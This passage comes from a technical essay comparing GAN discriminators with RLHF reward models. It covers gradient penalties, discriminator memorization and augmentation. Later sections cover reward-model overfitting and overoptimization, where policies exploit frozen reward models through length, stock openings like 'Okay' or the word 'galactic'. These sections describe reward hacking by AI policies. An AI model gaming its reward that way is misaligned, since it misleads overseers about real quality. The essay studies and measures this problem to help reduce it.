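| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

The classic loss with both penalties trained stably but still missed 307 modes, so stable training doesn't guarantee full variety. In this experiment, the penalties stabilized training, while full variety came from the relativistic loss. Packing also does well on this dataset, since PacGAN produced 992 modes, though with a different network.

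Both runs with R1 alone failed early. Varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the relativistic version from failing, so the strength of the penalty was not the only problem. In both runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated images, where R1 doesn't apply.

The local theory doesn't predict this failure because it describes training near a solution, where real and generated images nearly coincide and flattening the discriminator at the real images also flattens it at the generated ones. Early in training, the two sets of images are far apart, so a powerful discriminator can be flat at every real image and extremely steep at the generated ones, where the generator gets its gradient. The discriminator therefore needs regularizing at the generated images as well as the real ones.

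R1 alone can work, as it did in StyleGAN2 and for Mescheder and colleagues. The StackedMNIST runs show that it can also be insufficient, but they used a small network without normalization layers, so we can't infer from them how often it fails.

An RLHF reward model is at greater risk here, because any smoothness from its training applies mainly to answers like those in its training data, and the policy then moves towards other answers. R2 applies wherever the generator moves because each discriminator update measures the slope at the generator's current outputs, but a reward model with frozen weights can't be updated this way.

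Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that gradient penalties at the real and generated images still allow the discriminator to be steep between them. Suppose it scores a real image 0.5 higher than a generated image that is only 0.01 away. Its average slope along the line between them must then be 50, even if it is flat at both ends. If the generator's next image lands on the steep part, the generator receives a very large gradient. The paper proposed penalizing the slope along paths from generated to real images, as WGAN-GP does, but pushing it towards 0 instead of 1.

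R3GAN's results suggest that gradient penalties on both real and generated images are often enough to stabilize training. Thanh-Tung and colleagues also wanted the discriminator's scores to generalize to real images outside its training set, which stable training doesn't guarantee.

On FFHQ, a dataset of faces, at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of that improvement came directly from changes to the network rather than from the loss. In shorter runs, Huang and colleagues first stripped StyleGAN2 of its special features, which raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. Switching to the new loss and penalties lowered it to 11.65, and modernizing the network lowered it to 7.05. They credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the network. That is plausible, but they don't report testing it by training the modernized network with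 the old loss on faces.

### Larger networks

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) have since used the same recipe at larger scale in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*. They combined the relativistic loss with penalties on both real and generated images, and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They still had to lower the learning rate for wider networks, because training diverged if they only enlarged the networks.

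Their penalties only approximate the slope, because measuring it exactly requires taking the gradient of a gradient. Much of the software for large transformers did not support this when *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) introduced a version of R1 that takes less compute. This version adds a little noise to an image and penalizes the squared change in the discriminator's score.

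Gradient penalties on the discriminator aren't always enough to make training converge, though. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the relativistic loss with the R1 and R2 penalties on a standard transformer, and training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried. After 20 passes through the data, the FID was still above 170. They think this happened because a GAN's loss doesn't determine which noise input should produce which image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good pairings.

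Lin and colleagues' remedy is a quadratic pull on the generator, much like the one in the frozen Dirac-GAN. The noise has as many dimensions as the image, and the generator's loss penalizes the squared distance between each output and the noise that produced it. With a well-chosen strength, this pull lowered the FID after 20 passes to about 54. But it also biases the generator towards returning its input unchanged. The FID after 100 passes was 29.4 with a constant pull, and 8.51 when they gradually reduced the pull to a twentieth of its initial strength.

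Gradually weakening the pull towards the generator's starting point works because the discriminator is still learning. Take a Dirac-GAN with the data at 0, a gradient penalty weight of γ = 1 and a generator that starts at θ = 1. A pull of strength 0.5 holds the generator at about 0.72, and reducing the strength to 0.01 lets it come within 0.04 of the data. If the discriminator is frozen at ψ = 1, the same reduction moves the generator from 0 to −99, far away from the data.

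## BigGAN and StyleGAN2: discriminators that memorize their training data

Limiting a discriminator's slope doesn't stop it from memorizing its training data. A discriminator trains on the same photographs again and again, and with enough weights it can learn to recognize them instead of learning what makes an image realistic. Researchers found this memorization, called discriminator overfitting, in two leading image GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2. The BigGAN researchers thought a discriminator could memorize its data and still give the generator a useful training signal, while the StyleGAN2 researchers found that memorization ruined training when photographs were scarce.

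### BigGAN's collapse

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, built mostly by enlarging an existing design. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 2,048 images raised the Inception Score on ImageNet from 52.5 to 76.9, and making every layer 50% wider raised it to 93.0. But with all the improvements in place, training collapsed after about 165,000 steps on average, and image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps.

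The growing weights in BigGAN's generator were probably a symptom of its training collapse rather than the cause. The largest singular values of a few generator layers grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Brock and colleagues tried several ways of limiting these values, which prevented the explosions but not the collapse.

Constraining the discriminator prevented collapse but greatly lowered the Inception Score. An R1 penalty, which flattens the discriminator at real images, made training stable at a strength of 10 but lowered the score by 45%. At a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse, it still lowered the score by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the discriminator's features during training, had a similar effect. One run with dropout didn't collapse but never scored above 70, while unconstrained models reached about 99.

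Brock and colleagues let their models collapse and used copies saved shortly beforehand. This worked only because they had measures of quality separate from the adversarial training. The discriminator's loss gave no warning, since it drifted towards zero and jumped only when the models collapsed.

Brock and colleagues also tried freezing one network shortly before the collapse. When they froze the generator, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly fell. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss rose from its usual range of 0 to 3 to over 300. Under the hinge loss, that means the generated images had an average score of around 300, although scoring a real photograph above 1 does not reduce the discriminator's loss any further. They ran this experiment four years before the 2022 argument about the most facelike face, in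 which one participant objected that nobody freezes a discriminator. The generator failed much as the other side of that argument predicted.

### What the discriminator had memorized

A discriminator loss near zero suggested memorization. To check, Brock and colleagues ran real photographs through discriminators that had not yet collapsed. The discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of the training photographs, but only 50% to 55% of those in ImageNet's validation set, which they had not trained on. The gap appeared with every regularization method the researchers used.

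"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis", the BigGAN paper, describes the discriminator's 50–55% accuracy on validation images as no better than random guessing. But that test used only real photographs, so it doesn't show how generated images score in comparison, which is what matters for training the generator. The generator keeps producing new images, so the discriminator can't memorize them in advance, and a loss near zero means it still recognizes nearly all of them as generated. A discriminator that accepts half of all unfamiliar photographs but almost no generated images can still steer the generator towards realistic images.

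This fits Brock and colleagues' view that a discriminator's role is to distil the training data into a useful signal for the generator, and that it doesn't have to generalize. The generator didn't seem to copy the training images, since even the ones closest to its samples looked clearly different.

"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" suggests that memorization may have contributed to BigGAN's training collapse. Once the discriminator has memorized nearly all the training photographs, it scores them above 1, where they no longer affect the hinge loss. Its updates then come mostly from generated images and push scores down. Eventually many real photographs get low scores too, and the discriminator receives a burst of large corrections. The singular values of its weight matrices did show sudden spikes consistent with such bursts.

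However, the remedies this explanation suggests did not work. A Wasserstein loss still supplies a gradient for every photograph, but training with it became unstable within a few thousand steps. Raising the hinge loss's cutoff, to as high as three times its usual value, did not remove the spikes or prevent collapse. A smaller discriminator, with less capacity to memorize, gave worse results.

The stable runs on JFT-300M, which used 292 million photographs and lasted for hundreds of thousands of steps, are better evidence. With two discriminator updates per step, the discriminator sees each ImageNet photograph about 500 times in 165,000 steps, but each JFT photograph only a little more than twice, so it has much less opportunity to memorize them. But JFT is also more varied than ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show that the JFT runs were stable because the photographs were repeated less.

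### StyleGAN2 on shrinking datasets

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of dataset size in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* by training StyleGAN2 on random subsets of the same collections of faces and cats. In every run on faces, the FID fell at first and then began to rise, sooner for smaller subsets.

The discriminator gives each image a raw score, which is positive if it classifies the image as real. At first, the scores of training photographs and generated images overlapped. They then drifted apart, and the FID began to worsen at about the point where too little overlap remained. Held-out photographs meanwhile scored more and more like generated images, which showed that the discriminator was recognizing its training photographs rather than real photographs in general.

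Memorization harms the generator by making the gradients it receives less informative. Karras and colleagues found that these gradients became very simple as the discriminator came to rely on only a few features. The generator could then produce nonsense in every other respect. For example, if the discriminator recognized its training faces mainly by background colour, the generator would learn to match the background and would not be penalized for a misplaced eye.

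This seems to contradict the BigGAN researchers' relaxed view of memorization, but each conclusion may be right for its own dataset. Even a discriminator that memorizes may need many features to tell more than a million varied photographs from generated images, while a few are enough for a couple of thousand faces.

### Adaptive discriminator augmentation

The usual way to keep an image classifier from overfitting is augmentation, which means training it on randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of each image. If only a GAN's real images are augmented, the generator learns to produce rotated and recoloured images too. Karras and colleagues instead apply random changes to every image the discriminator receives, real or generated, including when the generator is training. The discriminator almost never receives an unaltered image, so it isn't obvious that the generator will learn to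 make unaltered ones.

A generator can still learn to match the real images when the discriminator receives only randomly altered copies, as long as the changes don't hide the differences between the two sets. Suppose a program rotates each image with probability p, choosing at random between 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The real photographs are all upright, but a faulty generator makes 10% of its images lying on their left side. At p = 0.8, the discriminator receives 40% of the real photographs upright and 20% on their left side, compared with 38% and 22% of the generated images. The fault is harder to detect than it would be without rotation, but the generator still has to make every image upright to match the real data. At p = 1, all four orientations are equally common in both sets, so the discriminator can't detect the fault.

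Karras and colleagues call an augmentation "non-leaking" if a generator whose augmented images match the augmented training images, as a distribution, must also match the originals. The augmentation doesn't have to be reversible for each image. Blacking out a random 90% of the images is non-leaking, because the other 10% still show what the originals were like. In practice, rotations began to leak somewhat before p, the probability of applying the augmentation, reached 1, and they considered values below 0.8 safe.

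An earlier method, balanced consistency regularization, trains the discriminator to give an image and its altered copy the same score. This makes the discriminator insensitive to the alteration, so the generator can produce altered images without penalty. When Karras and colleagues used the method with small shifts in position, the generated faces were shifted too. Their method avoids this because the discriminator still has to detect any difference between real and generated images that remains after augmentation.

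The best strength depends on the dataset. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation worked best. With 10,000, high values of p helped less, and with 140,000 (the full set of 70,000 plus mirror images), every kind of augmentation did harm. The need also grows during a run, so a fixed p tends to be too strong early on and too weak later. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) therefore adjusts p according to a measure of overfitting:

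r_t = E_train[sign(D(x))].

Here D(x) is the raw score, and sign is +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. r_t is 0 if half the training photographs score above zero and 1 if they all do. The target is 0.6, which means 80% score above zero.

Training starts with p = 0. After every four batches, or 256 images, the program calculates r_t. It raises p by a small fixed amount if r_t is above 0.6 and lowers p by the same amount if r_t is under 0.6, stopping at zero. If p takes 500,000 images to rise from 0 to 1, as Karras and colleagues suggest, each adjustment is about 0.0005.

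A more direct measure uses held-out photographs:

r_v = (E_train[D] − E_held-out[D]) / (E_train[D] − E_gen[D]).

If the discriminator's scores average 3 on training photographs, −1 on held-out photographs and −2 on generated images, then r_v is 4/5, so the held-out photographs score much more like generated images than like training photographs. Computing r_v requires setting photographs aside when there are already too few. The simpler r_t needs no held-out photographs, but it is a less specific sign of memorization, because training photographs also score above zero when the generator's images are easy to spot. Adjusting p by either measure gave better results than the best fixed p.

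### Results with small datasets

ADA helped most where StyleGAN2 had been doing badly, as these results for networks trained from scratch show.

| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast tissue under a microscope | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | About 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Cats | About 5,000 | 5.13 | 3.55 |
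| Wild animals | About 5,000 | 3.48 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10, without labels | 50,000 | 8.32 | 5.33 |

ADA often matched StyleGAN2's usual results with a tenth of the images. It also did much better than spectral normalization or WGAN-GP in the same tests. Shrinking the discriminator generally made the images worse and did not prevent overfitting, in line with the BigGAN result. With only 2,000 faces, though, the augmentation probability p rose close to 1, a level at which some augmentations leak into the generated images. The FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5.

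FID becomes unreliable on very small datasets. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of an imaginary generator that simply reproduces its 1,000 training faces, and it was no different from ADA's FID with 1,000 faces. At that size, FID can't distinguish a generator that makes new faces from one that copies old ones.

ADA is still a standard remedy. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, retested it alongside DiffAugment, a similar method of fixed strength that another group developed at the same time. Their FIDs for StyleGAN2 were:

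| Dataset | Training images | No augmentation | ADA | DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 119 | 207.88 | 37.71 | 53.83 |
| Faces | 1,127 | 183.98 | 16.67 | 42.83 |
| Faces | 19,451 | 18.43 | 12.24 | 11.44 |
| Scenes | 120 | 274.14 | 233.99 | 250.88 |
| Scenes | 1,200 | 90.56 | 59.79 | 62.86 |
| Scenes | 14,735 | 21.08 | 16.09 | 16.22 |

Both methods lowered the FID in every case but could not make up for a severe shortage of images. With 120 scenes, the results were still far from recognizable, and with 119 faces, De Mitri and colleagues could see mode collapse despite the much better FID. For BigGAN trained on the same 119 faces, however, DiffAugment worsened the FID from 278.97 to 390.61. *Beyond a Single Mode* (2025) also tests both methods as remedies for memorization, using medical images. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under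 Limited Data* (2025) takes a newer approach, varying the images' internal features instead of their pixels.

### What a small discriminator can miss

A discriminator of limited size can miss a lack of variety in the generator's images (see the discussion of packing). Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, using a measure they call the neural net distance. In its simplest form, this is the largest difference in average score between real and generated images that any discriminator of a given size can achieve. The formula resembles the one for the Wasserstein distance, but it limits the discriminator's size instead of its slope.

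Suppose that the discriminator has n weights and that training uses m real images. Leaving out constants that depend on the loss and on how sensitive the network is to its weights, the theorem requires

m ≥ C · n · log(n/ε) / ε².

With that many images, the distance measured on the samples is almost certainly within ε of the true distance, because n weights allow only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. Given enough images, every one of them has nearly the same average score on the sample as on the full distribution, so none can gain much by memorizing.

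The theorem also shows that a generator can produce nothing but m memorized images, whichever they are, and still come within ε of the real distribution by this measure. Arora and colleagues note that training the discriminator on more images doesn't help, because the limitation is the discriminator's size. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a guarantee about the game doesn't show that the game captures everything about the data.

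BigGAN fell far short of the theorem's condition, which requires many more photographs than weights. Its discriminator for 128 by 128 pixel images had 88 million weights, nearly 70 for every ImageNet photograph. The theorem covers the worst case, so missing the condition doesn't prove that a discriminator will memorize, but the theorem then gives no guarantee that it won't.

Even if a near-optimal generator with little variety exists, training might never find it. So in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for near-duplicates among generated faces. For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, a batch of about 400 faces had at least a 50% chance of containing a near-duplicate pair, which suggests the generator could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had over 200,000. The duplicates didn't look like copies of training photographs, so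 the generator's variety was limited even though it hadn't memorized its data. When Arora and Zhang enlarged only the discriminator, variety grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the theory.

### Reward models trained on fixed comparisons

A reward model can also overfit its fixed set of human comparisons. The InstructGPT researchers could train their reward model for only one pass through the data before its loss on held-out comparisons began to rise (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, *Iterative Data Smoothing*, 2024).

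Their explanation uses three possible answers to a prompt. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The dataset compares answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, but answers 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, answer 3 wins that single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If it does, the reward model can always reduce its training loss by raising answer 3's score further above answer 1's. A policy that maximizes the score then chooses answer 3, despite its true reward of 0.

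This error would barely change held-out accuracy. In a test set with the same mix of comparisons, only about one in a thousand involves answer 3, so ranking it wrongly lowers expected accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. Held-out loss is more sensitive because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but only if the test set includes one of these rare comparisons.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization directly. They trained 25 copies of a reward model on overlapping subsets of a dataset, so that each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. They calculated how much more often the copies ranked a pair correctly when they had trained on it. The copies ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, so they generalized far better than BigGAN's discriminator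 did.

The pairs that the reward model had to memorize were often exceptions to a simple rule it had learned. It generally gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that complied with the request, so it had to memorize cases where people chose a short answer or a refusal. On new pairs, it applied the rule, which a policy could exploit by writing longer answers. In one dataset, whose answers came from 21 language models, the reward model also learned which models people tended to like and used their style as a cue.

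Such cues can inflate held-out accuracy. If the test pairs come from the same 21 models, recognizing a popular model's style often gives the right answer, but it won't help much once all the answers come from a single policy. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on language models or groups of users absent from the training data. Their reward models were small, and they found associations rather than causes, but the problem doesn't depend on size, because a held-out set drawn from the same source as the training data will share its quirks.

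Held-out accuracy can understate how useful a GAN discriminator is and overstate how reliable a reward model is. BigGAN's discriminator scored badly on unfamiliar photographs but still trained an excellent generator, because it kept retraining on the generator's latest images. A frozen reward model gets no such updates and scores answers it never trained on throughout RLHF, so poor held-out accuracy is a serious warning. Good held-out accuracy is only weak reassurance, because the policy's answers may be unlike the ones in the test.

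Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times as long. GANs have the same problem when a perfect discriminator gives every generated image a 0. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may be nearly useless for another.

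Experiments with language models also show that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, which were used to train copies of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of its abilities while the other got much worse. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and even the top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy.

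## Overoptimization of a frozen reward model

We can test a reward model more directly than by measuring its benchmark accuracy if we optimize a policy against it and keep asking people whether the policy's answers are still improving, but this takes an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this by using a large reward model in place of the human judges, as described earlier.

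### The gold-model experiment

The stand-in, called the "gold" model, had 6 billion parameters, and the experiment treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which Gao and colleagues held back for testing. They used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy and optimized a language model against it, while the gold model scored the results separately.

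They optimized against the proxy in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the policy's weights, in most runs with no KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling drew n answers from the unchanged policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest. The distribution of answers selected this way has a KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

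One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, though. The best of 30,000 was a wrong answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. (The gold model is evidently a poor judge of riddles, but in this experiment its score is what counts.)

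Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises at first and later falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score R closely follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the original policy at 0. α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in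 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

### Where the peak lies and what moves it

For best-of-n, the gold score is R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000 and returns to zero at about 200 billion samples.

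The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.12, the peak is at d = 10.3, or a KL divergence of 106, and the gold score there is 1.24. The values of α and β are again made up, but they reflect a finding by Gao and colleagues that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak.

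Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.12 to 0.10 nearly doubles the distance to the peak and raises the peak by 62%.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while going through 8,000 different ones once improved it substantially.

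Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable policies, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

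Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although it raised the proxy score. It made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. But it matches the frozen Dirac-GAN, where the pull towards the starting point limited only how far the generator went.

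### How much reward a given KL can buy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward a policy is trained on rises roughly in proportion to √KL, where KL is the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. They suggested that when training changes the policy by a small amount δ, the reward changes in proportion to δ, while the KL divergence grows like δ² because it is at its minimum of zero when δ = 0.

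Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, dispute this as a general law and give an exact formula for the gain. Write λ for the strength of the KL penalty, since β is taken. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy, π*, gives

r = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z.

Now average both sides over the answers of π*, do the same over those of π_ref, and subtract. The terms with Z cancel, which leaves

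gain in reward = λ · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which counts the KL in both directions.

Whether this contradicts the square-root law depends on how the rewards of the reference model's answers are distributed. If they are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the two KL terms are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2 · KL), so the law holds. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right 1% of the time, the gain can't exceed 0.99. A policy that is always right reaches that gain at a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. If the rewards have a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, as in an exponential distribution, the gain eventually grows almost in proportion to KL. The square-root law is a good approximation for small changes to the policy and for Gaussian rewards, but it can be badly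 wrong in other cases.

In experiments on summarization and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every KL they tested. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. This fits the finding of Gao and colleagues, who also used PPO, that reinforcement learning uses KL inefficiently.

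The same theory explains why a reward model's errors do more harm as the penalty weakens. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus an error, the best policy for the proxy is the best policy for the true reward with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(error/λ) and then rescaled. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 0, and one answer in 10,000 is bad, with a true reward of −1 that the proxy overrates by 2 points, giving it a score of +1. Bad answers then make up 0.07% of the best policy's output for the proxy at λ = 0.5, 1.5% at λ = 0.2, and 69% at λ = 0.1. An error that seems harmless in one training run can therefore dominate the output of another that uses the same reward model with a weaker penalty.

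Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of KL depends on the number of human comparisons. They assume Gaussian rewards and prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit is the square-root law again. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks chasing the proxy's errors.

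This limit rises slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. √(log M) did fit better for the larger proxies.

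The proof assumes that the choice of which responses to compare doesn't depend on how good they are. This assumption fits a reward model that is trained once and then frozen. It fails if people compare responses from a policy that has already improved, a case Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

### What a frozen reward model never learns

Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the gold score. Answers with a proxy score of 2 then have an average gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. Half of the increase in proxy score is error, but the gold score still rises. It falls only if the proxy's errors get worse on the answers the policy is moving toward.

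Freezing the reward model makes overoptimization likely, because the model has learned only from the original policy's answers. If it has learned to favour length, the policy writes longer and longer answers, including many that the original policy would almost never have produced. Past some length people would prefer a shorter answer, but no comparison in the training data shows where that point is. A GAN discriminator would receive those long answers in its next batch, labelled as generated, and learn to lower their scores.

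Bai and colleagues measured the growing error by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores exceeded the second's by a growing margin. This gap probably understates the error, since both models were trained on similar answers and may share mistakes.

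### Iterated RLHF

The obvious remedy is iterated RLHF, which means collecting new human comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. This lies between a frozen critic and a GAN discriminator, because the reward model is corrected between rounds but stays frozen within each one.

Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks. In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Because RLHF reduces the variety of answers, they collected answers from several versions of the policy at once. They gathered 22,000 new comparisons in total.

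To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The other used equal parts of these initial-model comparisons, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Even with the weekly updates, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match the reward models' predictions.

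Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much iteration should help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model every time. If each round earns what the formula gives for a fresh start, the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

So k rounds add βd log k to the gold score. In the earlier example, with α = 0.4, β = 0.12 and d = 10.3, the gold score is 1.24 with one round and 2.95 with four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. If both assumptions held for any number of rounds, the highest achievable score would be proportional to the number of rounds, which is hard to believe.

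Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200, but after four rounds of retraining it stayed positive at those divergences.

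Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original weights each time worked best. Keeping old comparisons resembles keeping images from all past rounds to train a discriminator that would otherwise forget them. Restarting mattered because overoptimized policies were hard to recover. When the researchers carried the policy over from round to round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, so reinforcement learning had few different answers to reinforce. These results don't test Gao and colleagues' formula directly, because distances don't accumulate across rounds when the policy restarts, and the policies that were carried over had already trained past their peak.

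### Why each round costs so much

A discriminator's labels only record whether each image is real or generated, so they need no human annotators and are always correct, even when a generated image is flawless. BigGAN's discriminator received 4,096 new generated images for each generator step, or about 22,000 in five or six steps. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers needed five weeks to supply 22,000 comparisons.

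Human labels also get less reliable as the policy improves, because it is harder to pick the better of two good answers. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the initial model's answers, but only 67% of comparisons from the weekly rounds. The company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The cost explains why many projects train a reward model once and freeze it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls the iterated method effective but expensive and time-consuming. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source projects usually can't afford a continuing supply of human feedback. The team instead trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label the new answers. That makes refitting cheap, but the labelling model is frozen, so a policy can still learn to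 exploit its errors. The experiments by Gao's and Wolf's groups avoid this problem only because they define the gold model as correct.

### Refreshing the reward in 2026

Developers have partly moved away from reward models trained on preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests for code, and to written rubrics that a language model applies. A policy can also exploit a fixed rubric, by finding loopholes or behaving in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *CARE* (2026) therefore proposes updating rubrics during training. It presents this as an equivalent of collecting fresh human feedback, which it describes as expensive and slow.

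Baldo's group, mostly at Sword Health, still uses reward models for counselling and creative writing, where quality is hard to define with rules. When the group trained a counselling policy against a frozen reward model based on psychologists' preferences, the policy's reward kept rising while its score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. About 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

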